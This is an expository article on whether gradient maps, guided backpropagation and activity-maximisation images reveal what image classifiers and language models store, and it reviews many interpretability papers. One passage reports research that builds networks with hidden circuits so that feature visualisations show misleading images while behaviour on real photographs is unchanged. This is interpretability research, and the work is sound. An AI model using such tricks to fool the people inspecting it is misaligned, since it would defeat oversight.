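Only the gradient gives the product of the network's weights for that image. The other two methods drop negative signals, which represent evidence against a class. Their results are not templates, because their inner product with the image, plus b[x], generally doesn't equal the class score.

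### Clear pictures of the wrong thing

The altered methods give cleaner pictures. But Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) found in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* that guided backpropagation and deconvolution partly reconstruct the input image, almost regardless of the class.

For example, the two-pixel image (2, 1) might pass through eight first-layer filters: (1, 0), (1, 1), (0, 1), (−1, 1) and the negatives of these four. The image activates four of them, (1, 0), (1, 1), (0, 1) and (1, −1). Suppose the weights from these four units to class A are 1, −1, 1 and −1, and the weights to class B have the opposite signs.

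| Method | Picture for class A | Picture for class B |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (−1, 1) | (1, −1) |
| Guided backpropagation | (1, 1) | (2, 0) |

The gradients of the two classes are exact opposites, as they should be. Guided backpropagation keeps only the filters with positive weights. All active filters point roughly towards the image, so their sum does too. The pictures it produces for the two classes are both within 27 degrees of the direction of (2, 1), even though the gradients are opposite.

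Nie and colleagues prove that in a network with one convolutional layer, random weights and enough filters, guided backpropagation approximately returns the input image for every class. With many random filters, the deviations to either side of the image cancel out. The gradient, however, is random noise. The number of filters needed grows with the number of weights in each, so smaller filters make recovery easier. Nie and colleagues estimate that a few thousand 3 × 3 × 3 filters are enough for an error of 0.1.

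The experiments matched the theory. In a convolutional network with 256 random 7 × 7 × 3 filters, guided backpropagation produced a recognisable picture of the input, a tabby cat. In a random fully connected network with 4,096 hidden units, it produced only noise. Even with 70,000 hidden units and smaller images, the fully connected network reproduced the input less well than a convolutional network with 64 filters.

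Deconvolution also produced noise in the random convolutional network, because it ignores which units were on. Adding max-pooling made the picture recognisable. With pooling, deconvolution sends the signal back only to the unit with the largest value in each pooling square. That unit was usually on, so pooling restores the information about the image.

Trained weights change the pictures somewhat. In VGG-16 trained on ImageNet, the convolutional layers filter out patches that lack certain patterns, such as edges, so guided backpropagation recovers the object's outlines and omits much of the background. This filtering hardly depends on the class. Nie and colleagues picked random pairs of classes for 10,000 ImageNet images and compared the pictures produced for the two classes in each pair. The gradients differed much more between classes than the pictures from guided backpropagation or deconvolution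 did.

They also altered a photograph of a panda very slightly so that VGG-16 classified it as a busby, a tall fur hat. The gradient changed a lot, but the other two methods still showed the same panda. So a clear picture of a panda from those two methods is evidence more about the photograph than about what the network has stored.

### Testing pictures with random weights

If a picture shows something about a network's weights, it should change when we replace the weights with random numbers. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues applied this test to several methods of making such pictures in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). They randomised the weights of Inception v3, a network trained on ImageNet, from the top layer down in 17 steps, and compared the pictures at each step with the original. They ran the same test on smaller networks trained on images of handwritten digits (MNIST) and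 clothing.

The gradient passed Adebayo and colleagues' randomisation test because its correlation with the original gradient, taking signs into account, fell to about zero almost as soon as they had randomised the top layers. Guided backpropagation failed because, they reported, its pictures didn't change however many layers they randomised.

That last result was partly a mistake. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (*When Explanations Lie*, 2019) found a bug in the code that had kept the pictures identical even when the early layers were random. With the bug fixed, guided backpropagation is sensitive to the early layers but not to the later ones. This agrees with Nie and colleagues, who found that randomising only the first convolutional layer of VGG-16 blurred the picture, while randomising all its fully connected layers made almost no difference.

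Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on randomly shuffled labels until the networks had memorised more than 95% of the training set. These networks could not have learned what the members of a class have in common. Their gradients differed substantially from those of normally trained networks. The guided backpropagation images also changed visibly, but they still highlighted most of the digit in MNIST images, so a viewer could easily have mistaken them for a sensible explanation.

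Multiplying the gradient by the image, another common way to display the gradient, was also misleading. The shape of a bird remained visible after several steps of randomisation because it came from the photograph.

*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) supported the earlier result for gradients, finding that all the tested methods that leave the gradient calculation unmodified are sensitive to random weights. But this sensitivity doesn't show that a picture is meaningful, because replacing one factor of a product with random numbers almost always changes the product, whether or not it looked like anything before.

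Failing the test does not make a picture useless either. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images containing two objects, such as a shape and a digit, and trained one network to name the shape and another to name the digit. The gradient and guided backpropagation both highlighted the object each network was trained to name, and passed this modified test. The paper argues that the original test's results depend on the kind of images used. Guided backpropagation can therefore show which part of an image a network relies on, but this is different from showing how the network represents a class.

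### Why later layers can drop out

Sixt and colleagues found the same weakness in many other methods that alter the gradient. Several of these methods divide a class score among the pixels. Starting at the top layer, they pass each unit's share of the score down to its inputs in proportion to each input's positive contribution. Each layer then corresponds to a matrix with no negative entries, and the final picture comes from the product of these matrices.

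Sixt and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, such a product approaches a rank-one matrix as the number of layers grows. All columns of a rank-one matrix point in the same direction, so multiplying it by any vector gives the same picture, apart from its strength and sign.

For example, the columns of the matrix with rows (1, −1) and (1, 1) are perpendicular, and they stay perpendicular however often we multiply the matrix by itself. If we replace the −1 with 0, the columns become (1, 1) and (0, 1), which are 45 degrees apart. Multiplying ten of these layers together gives the columns (1, 10) and (0, 1), which are less than 6 degrees apart. If each column were the picture for one class, the two pictures would be nearly the same.

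Sixt and colleagues measured this by sending random signals back from a high layer and checking how similar pairs of them had become in lower layers. They used 200 images per network and five random signals per image. In VGG-16 and ResNet-50, most of the altered methods brought the signals to a cosine similarity of at least 0.99, where 1 means the same direction. In a CIFAR-10 network with only six layers, the median similarity for one popular method was above 0.999999.

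The methods whose signals converged gave almost the same picture for the correct class and a random one. One of them produced nearly identical pictures for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel". The ordinary gradient didn't converge, and neither did DeepLIFT, an altered method that lets positive and negative contributions affect each other.

The rank-one theorem doesn't cover guided backpropagation, because the extra rule at each ReLU means the backward pass is no longer a product of fixed matrices. Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025), in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, criticise earlier theories for each explaining only some of the methods. They argue that guided backpropagation and the methods that count only positive contributions both fail because removing negative terms brings the result closer to the direction of the input. Their proof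 covers random networks with one hidden layer and needs weaker assumptions about the weights than Nie and colleagues' proof does.

The theorem may also be a problem for the rendering model, although Sixt and colleagues don't discuss it. Because the model doesn't allow negative numbers, its layers above the first form a product of non-negative matrices. The pictures of different classes should therefore become more alike as the model gets deeper. Classes can stay distinct if they use different switches or parts that don't overlap, and local connections slow the convergence. But negative weights are a simpler way to keep classes distinct, which is a good reason for trained networks to have them.

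### How many images share a template

An input-dependent template tells us more if it applies to many images. Two recent papers use spline theory to study the regions themselves.

*AffineLens* (Wei, Qi and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for listing every region within a chosen set of inputs, such as all images whose pixel values lie within certain limits. Within a region, the boundary at which a unit in the next layer turns on or off is flat, so linear programming, a standard method for problems with linear constraints, can determine whether the boundary cuts through the region. The algorithm moves from each region to its neighbours until it has found all the regions into which one layer divides the inputs, and then divides each of them further with the next layer.

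For each region, the method returns a point inside it, from which we can calculate the region's template and bias. In principle, this gives a complete list of a network's products, whereas sampling images at random can miss small regions, and earlier exact tools such as SplineCam work only on two-dimensional slices of the input space. But because the number of regions can grow exponentially with depth, a complete list is realistic only for small networks or small sets of inputs.

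In *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness*, Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues (2026) counted how many boundaries between regions cut through a small neighbourhood of each input over the course of training. Late in training, the boundaries move away from the data, so each input lies in a larger region. At about the same time, the networks become harder to fool with small changes to the input.

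Fahradyan and colleagues attribute the larger regions to "massive activations", a handful of values inside a network that are far larger than the rest. To test this, they set the four largest values to zero in a small language model trained on Shakespeare. The number of nearby boundaries rose from 11.65 to 43.09, and the share of predictions that survived an attack fell from 59.4% to 2.0%. Setting four random values to zero had almost no effect. But removing the large values also cut the model's ordinary accuracy from 63.5% to 26.0%, so some of the lost robustness may come from general damage to the model.

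If these results hold more widely, a template from a fully trained network is valid over a larger region around its input than one from earlier in training. The larger region makes the template a better summary of the network's behaviour near that input, but doesn't make the template look any more like the class.

### Language models and other transformers

We generally can't divide a transformer's inputs into regions with one exact linear map each, because transformers use smooth functions instead of ReLUs, divide by the size of their activations, and combine information from different words with weights that depend on the input.

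*Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (Golden, 2025) shows how to write an exact linear map for a single input, even though these models use smooth nonlinear functions. Many of these functions are the product of the input and a factor that depends on it. If we calculate this factor for one input and then treat it as a constant, the function becomes linear.

The Swish function multiplies x by a factor between 0 and 1 that depends on x. At x = 2, the factor is about 0.88 and the output is 1.76. Freezing the factor at 0.88 gives a linear function with the same output at x = 2. The ordinary gradient there is 1.09, and multiplying x by it would give 2.18 instead. For a ReLU, the frozen factor and the gradient are the same.

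Golden froze the corresponding factors throughout several open language models, including versions of Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3, the largest with 70 billion parameters. Many of these models have no biases, so the resulting linear map alone should reproduce the model's output, and it did, with a relative error of about one in a million at standard precision. For a single input word, the map is again a product of one matrix per layer. Longer texts add terms that connect different words.

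An exact match is weaker evidence here than in a ReLU network. Infinitely many matrices turn one given list of numbers into another, so reproducing a single output doesn't identify the right one. In a ReLU network, the template must also work for every other input in the region, so only one template fits. Golden's matrix depends on the choice of what to freeze, and Golden notes that it would be extremely different even for a nearby input.

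There is some evidence that the matrices are meaningful. Golden found that only a few directions in each matrix account for most of its effect, and translated these directions into words. For the text "The bridge out of Marin is the", the words included "bridge", "Marin" and "Golden", as well as plausible next words such as "most". In a version of Llama 3.2 with 28 layers, the directions became readable only in the later layers.

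Golden also took the matrix for "The Golden Gate" from a middle layer and applied it while a model was continuing a different text. Given "Here is a painting of the", Qwen 3 went on to describe the Golden Gate Bridge, so the matrix had a related effect even on a text for which it wasn't exact. The effect was sometimes crude. Given a sentence about visiting New York, Gemma 3 invented a Broadway show called "The Golden Gate Bridge Bridge". Golden calls these results a pilot.

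## What do activity-maximisation images reveal about stored appearance?

An input-dependent template may just copy the photograph it belongs to. Activity maximisation avoids this by starting from a blank or random image and changing its pixels until the score for a class is high. If an ostrich appears, it must come from the network or from the rules of the search. Patel and colleagues treat these images as evidence for their theory and derive a formula for them.

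### Climbing the class score

The pictures they discuss come from *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, by Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman. For a class c, the method looks for the image I with the highest value of

S_c(I) − λ‖I‖²

where S_c(I) is the class score and λ sets the strength of a penalty on large pixel values. The search works like training, except that the weights stay fixed and the pixels change:

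1. Start with every pixel at zero. The network works on differences from the average training image, so zero stands for that average.
2. Compute the gradient of the expression above for every pixel by backpropagation.
3. Move each pixel a small step in the direction that raises the value.
4. Repeat until the value stops rising, then add the average training image back.

For a one-layer classifier, activity maximisation returns the template. In the four-pixel example, class A has the template (1, 1, 1, 0). With λ = ½ and steps of half the gradient, the image goes from (0, 0, 0, 0) to (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0), then to (0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0), and approaches (1, 1, 1, 0). Without the penalty, each step would add another (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0), and the first three pixel values would grow without limit.

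In a deep network, the gradient of the score is the input-dependent template, which can change at every step of the search. When the search settles, the gradients of the score and the penalty cancel, so the final image equals its own template divided by 2λ. In a network made of linear pieces, Patel and colleagues' two recipes therefore give the same result. The class-maximising image is a product of all the layers' weights, with the ReLU and pooling choices that this image produces.

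Simonyan and colleagues maximised a class's raw score instead of its probability, because a search can raise the probability by lowering the scores of other classes. If there are only two classes, with scores of 2 and 1, the first has a probability of 73%. Lowering the second score to −3 raises this to 99.3%, although the image contains no more evidence for the first class. They also tried maximising the probability and found the results "not visually prominent".

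Maximising the raw score has a drawback too, because the resulting image can differ between sets of weights that give the same probabilities. In the earlier example of discriminative relaxation, the best image for class A has three bright pixels with one set of weights and only one with the other. Maximising the probability of A against B pushes the image towards (0, 1, 0, −1) with either set, but this shows only the contrast between the classes.

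Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, a survey of the field, point out another effect of using raw scores. An image that maximises the score for "hartebeest" is likely to give "impala" a high score as well, because the two antelopes look similar. (This is Anh Nguyen, not the Tan Nguyen who worked on the Deep Rendering Model.)

The network in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* had five convolutional and three fully connected layers. Its training set had 1.2 million ImageNet photographs, not the 15 million that Patel and colleagues mention. The paper shows images for twelve classes, including dalmatian, lemon, limousine and ostrich. The objects are recognisable but don't form a normal scene. Each image contains several copies or fragments of the object, in different poses and with unnatural colours. The ostrich image, for instance,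 has several heads without bodies.

### A formula for the best image

Patel and colleagues explain the copies with a short derivation. They start from their model's score for class c, the inner product of the image with the template μ(c, g) for the best pose g. They look for the image with the highest score in four steps:

1. Swap the order of the two searches, so that the pose comes first and the image second.
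2. Cut the image into patches. The inner product is then a sum with one term per patch.
3. Find the best content for each patch separately.
4. Let each patch have its own best pose, g*ᵢ for patch i.

The best image is then proportional to

Σᵢ μ(c, g*ᵢ)

where each term contributes only the pixels of its own patch. The result is a collage in which each patch can show the object in a different pose, as in the published pictures.

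As written, the score in this derivation has no maximum, because doubling every pixel doubles it. Patel and colleagues assume earlier in the paper that images have length 1, and adding that condition here gives the score a maximum. The penalty used by Simonyan and colleagues has much the same effect, because if doubling every pixel doubles the score, the penalty changes the length of the best image but not its direction.

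The fourth step, which chooses the best pose for each patch separately, is harder to justify, because until then one pose has to fit all the patches. The new total is at least as high as the total for the best single pose, and the two are equal only if one pose is best for every patch. The collage therefore comes from this step, not from the model's score as originally defined.

Suppose a class has two poses, (1, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1), and images must have length 1. We can compare an image of one pose with an equal blend of both:

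| Image | Score if one pose must fit the whole image | Score if each half picks its own pose |
|---|---|---|
| One pose: (0.71, 0.71, 0, 0) | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| Blend: (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 2 |

The image that maximises activity shows a single object when the whole image has one pose, but a blend of objects when each half has its own pose.

It is reasonable to assume that poses are local, since max-pooling selects locally and the rendering model already gives each patch its own nuisances. Under that assumption, the copies support Patel and colleagues' claim that they are "strong confirming evidence that the underlying model is a mixture" over poses.

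But a mixture doesn't have to be factorised. The derivation uses the templates μ(c, g) but not the chain of matrices that produces them, so a shallow model with a table of templates for each patch would give the same collage.

Class-maximising images cannot show how a network stores its templates, because the search for them uses only the score and its gradient. Both depend on what the network computes, not on how its weights are arranged. If we multiplied two adjacent linear layers into one, every score and image would stay the same.

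### Copies without poses

The copies also have a simpler explanation that does not involve poses. Suppose a network applies one ostrich-head detector at every position and adds up the responses. An image of length 1 with a single head scores 1. With nine heads, each must be a third as strong to keep the length at 1, but together they score 9 × ⅓ = 3. In general, k copies multiply the score by the square root of k.

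If the network took the maximum over all positions instead of the sum, nine heads would score only ⅓, and a single head would be best. In networks like the one in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, max-pooling keeps only the largest response within each small square, and the fully connected layers then add up evidence from across the image. Extra heads can therefore raise the score if they fall in different squares.

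Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016) explain in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* that, during the search, the gradient for "ostrich" both strengthens the ostriches already in the image and starts new ones elsewhere, and that the two effects can't be separated.

They also note that most training images contain no such repetition. A typical photograph in the class "beacon" shows one lighthouse, but activity maximisation produces an image with several lighthouses or pieces of them. Since lighthouses nearly always stand upright, a sum over positions seems a more natural explanation here than a mixture over poses.

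To get rid of the copies, Nguyen and colleagues began the search with heavy smoothing, which produces one blurry object, and then sharpened it in five phases. Over the first three phases, of 150 steps each, they enlarged the canvas from 227 to 272 and then 327 pixels across, while keeping the updates near the centre. They then refined only the centre for 30 steps and finished with 10 steps over the whole image. The resulting images had far fewer duplicated fragments. The "milk can" image, for example, showed one can in the middle.

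The network was the same in both cases, so the number of copies tells us little about what it has stored.

### One class, several kinds of picture

Separate poses would be better evidence for a mixture if they appeared in separate pictures. Nguyen and colleagues produced such pictures by starting the search from different images. For each class, they recorded the 4,096 outputs of the network's second-to-last layer for about 1,300 training images. They reduced these outputs to two numbers per image, placing similar images close together, and divided the images into ten clusters. They then started a search from the average of the 15 images nearest each cluster's centre.

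The images for the class "bell pepper" showed a single red pepper on a white background, a group of red ones, yellow ones, and green ones on the plant. Those for "movie theater" showed rows of seats and the outside of the building at night. Those for "grocery store" showed shelves of produce and a shopfront seen from the car park.

The starting images contain information from real photographs, such as the general layout of colours, so some of the variety comes from them. But the search didn't always preserve what the starting image showed. When it started from stuffed or cut-open peppers, it produced whole ones. Some clusters for the "ostrich" unit consisted mostly of other animals, such as wild dogs, cows and giraffes, but the search still produced ostriches from them.

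In another experiment, Nguyen and colleagues started from a blend of two photographs of the same class, such as ostrich heads against a blue sky and distant ostriches on a grassy plain. The search usually ended with one type of scene or the other.

The two-pose example behaves like this if one pose has to fit the whole image. Starting from (0.6, 0.6, 0.4, 0.4), the first pose has the higher score, so the gradient is (1, 1, 0, 0) and the penalty gradually shrinks the last two values toward zero. If a different pose could fit each half, the gradient would be (1, 1, 1, 1) and the image would remain a blend.

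Even when the search started from a single photograph and kept its type of scene, the resulting image contained more than one ostrich. The network seems to represent one kind of scene across the whole image while allowing fragments to repeat within it. This fits the coarse-to-fine levels of the Deep Rendering Model quite well. But a shallow model could produce the same result with a separate set of patch templates for each kind of scene.

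The pictures also include things that are not part of the object. To maximise the "fishing reel" score, the search added more fish, not reels, to a picture of a fish on grass. The class score evidently rises with anything that tends to appear with reels, so a class-maximising image shows what counts as evidence for the class, not only what its members look like.

### How the rules of the search shape the picture

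If we maximise a class score with no restrictions beyond a step size, we usually get noise. The survey by Nguyen and colleagues includes an image that a version of AlexNet classifies as a bell pepper, although people see only fine, brightly coloured speckle. Researchers therefore add image priors, rules that favour images with some property of natural photographs.

The length penalty is one such rule. Mahendran and Vedaldi (2016), in *Visualizing deep convolutional neural networks using natural pre-images*, use three others:

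- They limit the strength of each pixel. A pixel at twice the typical strength costs 64 times as much as a typical one, and anything stronger is forbidden.
- They penalise total variation, which measures how much neighbouring pixels differ. In their usual setting, it is the sum of the squared differences. A row of pixels 0, 1, 0, 1 costs 3, while 0, 0, 1, 1 costs only 1, so the search prefers larger shapes to speckle.
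- They shift the image by a random amount before each step, which they call jitter. A pattern that works only at one exact position then stops paying off, and the picture becomes crisper.

These rules are still in use. *SALVE* (2025) combines a length penalty, total variation and random transformations to visualise features inside a network.

All these priors concern small neighbourhoods of pixels, so they don't make the whole picture coherent. The survey describes a more powerful approach, which searches the outputs of a generator, a network trained to produce realistic images. The generator turns a list of 4,096 numbers into an image, and the search changes those numbers instead of the pixels. The objects look much more natural, but the generator has learned from ImageNet what natural objects look like. A realistic ostrich may therefore reflect the generator's training rather than what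 the classifier has learned about ostriches.

*A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) shows that maximising s(x) − λR(x), where s is a unit's response and R is a penalty, gives the most probable image under a distribution proportional to exp(s(x) − λR(x)). The penalty therefore acts as a hidden assumption about which images are common, and this assumption affects the resulting image.

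They add that the most probable image can be very untypical. Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time. The most probable sequence of 100 tosses is 100 heads, but it almost never occurs, because nearly all actual sequences have around 60 heads. Similarly, the image with the highest possible response can be unlike any of the images that normally activate the unit.

Zhou and colleagues prefer to sample from a distribution that favours natural images that produce strong responses. They use a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise step by step, and nudge the image towards a stronger response at each step. They tested this on DINOv3, a recent vision network, using features from a sparse autoencoder, which represents a layer's outputs with many features, only a few of which are active at once.

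For 100 random features, they compared the samples with images from two earlier methods. One was MACO, a form of activity maximisation. The other, DiffExplainer, searches for a text prompt that makes an image generator produce strongly activating images. They tuned all three to reach similar responses. Four people then rated how clearly each set of images showed a common idea, on a scale from 1 to 4:

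| Method | Average response | Human rating |
|---|---|---|
| MACO | 16.51 | 1.92 |
| DiffExplainer | 15.34 | 1.95 |
| Zhou and colleagues' sampling | 16.20 | 2.92 |

Images that produce almost the same response can therefore look very different, and the method determines which of them we see. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their prior may favour natural-looking images and miss unnatural-looking patterns that affect the network's response.

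### Using real photographs as a guide

*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) searches for an image whose internal responses have the same distribution as those of real photographs, instead of maximising the score. To visualise a class, it passes photographs of that class through the network, sorts the responses in each channel by size, and adjusts the new image until its sorted responses match. Sorting discards the positions, so the method doesn't copy the layout of any photograph. It still discourages unnatural repetition, because an image with ten heads would produce too many high values.

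They then checked whether ResNet-50 assigned each picture to the intended class. They also gave the pictures to CLIP, a pair of networks for images and text that had learned from captioned pictures and had no part in making these ones.

| Method | Correct according to ResNet-50 | Correct according to CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Fourier (maximises the score, adjusting waves instead of pixels) | 21.3% | 6.7% |
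| MACO (the same, with the strength of each wave fixed) | 29.4% | 12.9% |
| DeepInversion (also matches some statistics of real images) | 100% | 29.9% |
| VITAL | 99.9% | 66.6% |
| Real photographs | – | 69.1% |

Surprisingly, in the first two rows, ResNet-50 assigned most of the pictures to a class other than the one whose score they were meant to maximise. Görgün and colleagues attribute these misclassifications to irrelevant features. Maximising one class's raw score also does not stop other classes' scores from rising, as with the hartebeest and the impala.

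People also preferred VITAL's pictures. In one task of a user study, 58 participants described pictures without knowing their class. Their descriptions of VITAL's pictures were considerably closer to the correct class name than their descriptions of the other methods' pictures.

However, these pictures are weaker evidence of stored appearance than they look. The photographs that guide the search already show what the class looks like, so its appearance doesn't have to come from the weights. The network determines which properties of the photographs survive, but we can't tell from the picture which parts the network could have supplied by itself. Görgün and colleagues raise the same objection to generators, because one can't separate a generator's contribution from that of the network under study.

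### Pictures from a network that never learned to draw

A prior with no information about objects would make a much better test. In *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, Fort and Whitaker (2025) used one to produce recognisable scenes from CLIP, which nobody had trained to generate images. They chose a text, such as "a photo of a volcanic eruption in Iceland", and searched for an image that CLIP matched closely to it.

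Their main change was to write the image as a sum of image layers at many resolutions, from a single pixel stretched over the whole image to 224 × 224 pixels. The search adjusts all the image layers at once, and a final function squeezes the sum into the range of valid pixel values.

This works partly because a coarse pixel receives the sum of the gradients of the pixels it covers. If it covers four neighbouring pixels with gradients 1, −1, 1 and −1, the sum is 0 and its value doesn't change. If the gradients are all 1, the sum is 4 and its value changes quickly. Broad shapes therefore grow faster than speckle. Fort and Whitaker say that they don't have a complete theory of why the method avoids noise so well.

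Each image took 100 steps. Each step averaged over 32 randomly shifted and slightly noisy copies and used three versions of CLIP together. One version was enough, though the results were slightly worse. For one prompt, adjusting the pixels directly gave noise. Adding the random shifts and noise and the extra versions of CLIP gave some structure, and then adding the layers of different resolutions gave a coherent picture.

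They also started from photographs instead of text. CLIP reduces the 150,528 values of an image to 512 numbers. The search recovered the main objects, the layout and the style from these numbers, but not the fine details.

This is the best evidence so far that a network trained only to match or classify images can contain much information about how things look. The layers of different resolutions favour smooth shapes, but they contain no information about volcanoes, so the volcano must come from CLIP. Fort and Whitaker mainly show examples and don't measure image quality. They also found that some versions of CLIP made poor generators for no obvious reason. CLIP also learned from captions, which describe much more of a picture than a single class label does.

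The copies reappeared here. To avoid overlaying several images, Fort and Whitaker steered the search away from images that resembled the text "multiple exposure". For pictures of flags, they also steered it towards the text "cohesive single subject". Evidently, CLIP's match with the original text was not enough to ensure one object per picture.

None of this shows where in CLIP the information is stored. The search uses the whole network, so it would work equally well if most of CLIP's information about volcanoes were in one layer.

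### Why robust classifiers give clearer objects

Other researchers got clear pictures by changing how they trained the classifier. Adversarial training shows the network images altered slightly to fool it and trains it to classify them correctly. Evans (2019), in *Sensory Optimization*, presents class images from a ResNet trained this way. The images for "dog", "bird" and "insect" look like animals, which Evans calls surprising, since the network learned only to tell the animals apart. A person can distinguish a zebra from a horse by its stripes without being able to draw either.

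A likely explanation is that robust networks can't rely on faint patterns. Suppose a measurement of shape is +1 for horses and −1 for deer, but has the wrong sign for one image in ten. A measurement of a faint texture is always +0.01 for horses and −0.01 for deer. Ordinary training favours the texture because it is never wrong, and activity maximisation can then raise the horse score with texture that people barely notice. An attacker who may change each measurement by 0.1 can reverse the sign of the texture measurement but not that of the shape measurement. A network trained against this attacker has to use the shape, so activity maximisation has to draw the shape to raise the horse score.

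Starting the search from random images with statistics matched to training photographs improved the pictures somewhat. But the search used no elaborate prior, so most of the improvement probably comes from the network's weights.

An ordinary ResNet and a robustly trained one combine their layers in the same way, but only the robust one produces clear images of animals with so little help. Whether the combined weights look like an object therefore depends on the training objective, so a clear image of a dog from a robust network doesn't show that an ordinary network has stored a similar one.

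### Do photographs take the same route?

Even a clear class image might not show how the network recognises photographs. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, first demonstrated this by building networks for which activity maximisation produces misleading images. They modified Inception-V1, an ImageNet classifier, by adding a small circuit that distinguishes photographs from the artificial images that occur during the process. A "feather" unit still responds to feathers in photographs, but it responds to something else in artificial images, so maximising its activity produces an image of a doughnut.

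The circuit distinguished the two kinds of image with 99.49% accuracy. When Geirhos and colleagues used it to change the activity-maximisation images of all the class units in Inception-V1, the network's accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. In a ResNet-50, they used a different method to make all 512 units of a layer produce nearly the same image without reducing the network's accuracy.

Ordinary networks aren't deliberately built with such circuits, so Geirhos and colleagues also tested an unaltered Inception-V1. They passed class images and photographs through it and compared the responses in each layer. On their scale, 1 is the similarity between two photographs of the same class, and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes. In roughly the first two thirds of the layers, the class images scored close to 0, so the responses to an artificial cat resembled those to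 a photograph of a cat about as little as the responses to a photograph of a pizza did. The similarity rose only in the last third.

An artificial cat that activates different units from a real one also has a different product of weights. Activity maximisation may therefore give a genuine product of all the layers' weights that the network never uses for actual cats.

The test covered one network and one method of making the images. Some difference in the early layers is expected because artificial images have odd colours and textures, but the mismatch extended to middle layers that supposedly respond to parts of objects. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that people should use such images to explore ideas about a network, not to confirm them. They also cite earlier experiments, including two led by Zimmermann, in which people often struggled to make sense of the images.

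Finally, they proved that we generally can't predict a function's other values from where it is highest and lowest, even for some very simple functions. Suppose an image has two pixels, p and q, with values between 0 and 1. One unit computes (3p + q)/4 and another computes (p + 3q)/4. Both are highest at (1, 1) and lowest at (0, 0), so their pictures are identical. But for the image (1, 0), the first unit gives 0.75 and the second gives 0.25.

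Limiting the length of the image instead of the range of its pixels would distinguish these two units. The best image of length 1 is about (0.95, 0.32) for the first and (0.32, 0.95) for the second, which reveals their weights up to a scale factor. In a deep network, though, even with this limit, the best image would reveal only the combination of weights that applies to that image.

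## Can networks be designed so that their combined weights are readable?

Multiplying an ordinary classifier's weights together gives a different result for each image, leaves out the biases and often shows nothing recognisable. Researchers have tried to avoid these problems by designing networks differently. Some of these networks' combined weights look like objects, although the clearest come from very small networks.

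### From strokes to digits

Sparse coding describes an image as a sum of a few building blocks, called atoms, from a large collection called a dictionary. If the atoms are the columns of a matrix D₁, the image is D₁γ₁. The code γ₁ lists the strength of each atom, and nearly all of its entries are zero.

Papyan, Romano and Elad introduced a convolutional version with several layers in *Convolutional Neural Networks Analyzed via Convolutional Sparse Coding* (2016). They treat the code γ₁ as something to be built from atoms too, so γ₁ = D₂γ₂, where γ₂ is also sparse. With three layers, the image is

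D₁ D₂ D₃ γ₃

This resembles the chain of matrices in the Deep Rendering Model, but here the dictionaries are the same for every image and only the code γ₃ changes. We can therefore multiply the dictionaries once and look at the columns of the product. In the four-pixel example with all switches on, the columns of D₁ are the four bars and dots, and the columns of D₁D₂ are the pictures of classes A and B. The code (1, 0) selects class A.

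Sulam, Papyan and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-Layer Convolutional Sparse Modeling*, trained a three-layer model on MNIST. For each batch of digits, they searched for sparse codes γ₃ that reproduced the images well, and then adjusted the dictionaries to reduce the remaining error. They also set small weights in D₂ and D₃ to zero. The atoms grew from layer to layer:

| Product | Atoms | Size in pixels | What the atoms look like |
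|---|---|---|---|
| D₁ | 32 | 7 × 7 | Small edges and blobs |
| D₁D₂ | 128 | 15 × 15 | Slightly more complex edges |
| D₁D₂D₃ | 1,024 | 28 × 28 (the whole image) | Digits or parts of digits |

A filter in D₂ has 5 × 5 × 32 = 800 weights, but 99% are zero, so it combines about eight atoms from the first layer. A filter in D₃ has 6,272 weights, but 99.8% are zero, so it combines about a dozen of the pieces formed by D₂. Multiplying a D₃ filter by D₁D₂ gives a picture of a 6, even though the filter's dozen nonzero weights don't look like one.

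The zeros are necessary. If D₃ were filled with random numbers, even a very sparse γ₃ would give a γ₂ with no zeros. The model would then not describe any image, because no image would have sparse codes at every layer.

This is the clearest example of factorised storage, but Sulam and colleagues trained the product of the layers to redraw digits without using labels, so none of its 1,024 atoms belongs to a class. To classify digits, they trained a separate linear classifier on the codes of a similar model and reached an error of 1.15%.

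The link to convolutional networks is also weaker than the pictures suggest. According to *On Multi-Layer Basis Pursuit, Efficient Algorithms and Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018), a network whose weights are the transposed dictionaries gives stable estimates of the codes if these are sparse enough. But the network has to estimate γ₁, γ₂ and γ₃ in that order. Sulam and colleagues tested a more careful layer-by-layer method on 500 digits with known codes and a little added noise. It found only a small fraction of the correct nonzero positions. It tended to produce a γ₁ that fit the pixels well but that the second dictionary couldn't generate. Searching for γ₃ directly, using the full product of the dictionaries, made almost no mistakes.

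That search is slow, because each step needs a pass through all the layers and back. Sulam and colleagues estimate that training takes τ + TL times as much computation as for a similar convolutional network, where τ is the number of search steps, T the number of updates per dictionary and L the number of layers. With 50 search steps, one update per dictionary and three layers, training would take 53 times as much. The model also has no pooling, and their experiments on real images used only MNIST.

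### Units that reward alignment

B-cos networks are ordinary classifiers with a different kind of unit. The inner product of weights w and input x equals ‖w‖ ‖x‖ cos(x, w), where cos(x, w) is the cosine of the angle between them. An ordinary unit can therefore give a large output because its weights resemble the input or simply because its weights are large. Böhle, Fritz and Schiele (2022), in *B-cos Networks*, removed the second option and strengthened the first. Their unit computes

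(ŵ · x) × |cos(x, w)|^(B − 1)

where ŵ is w rescaled to length 1. With B = 1, this is an inner product with weights of fixed length. Higher values of B reduce the output whenever the weights and the input point in different directions.

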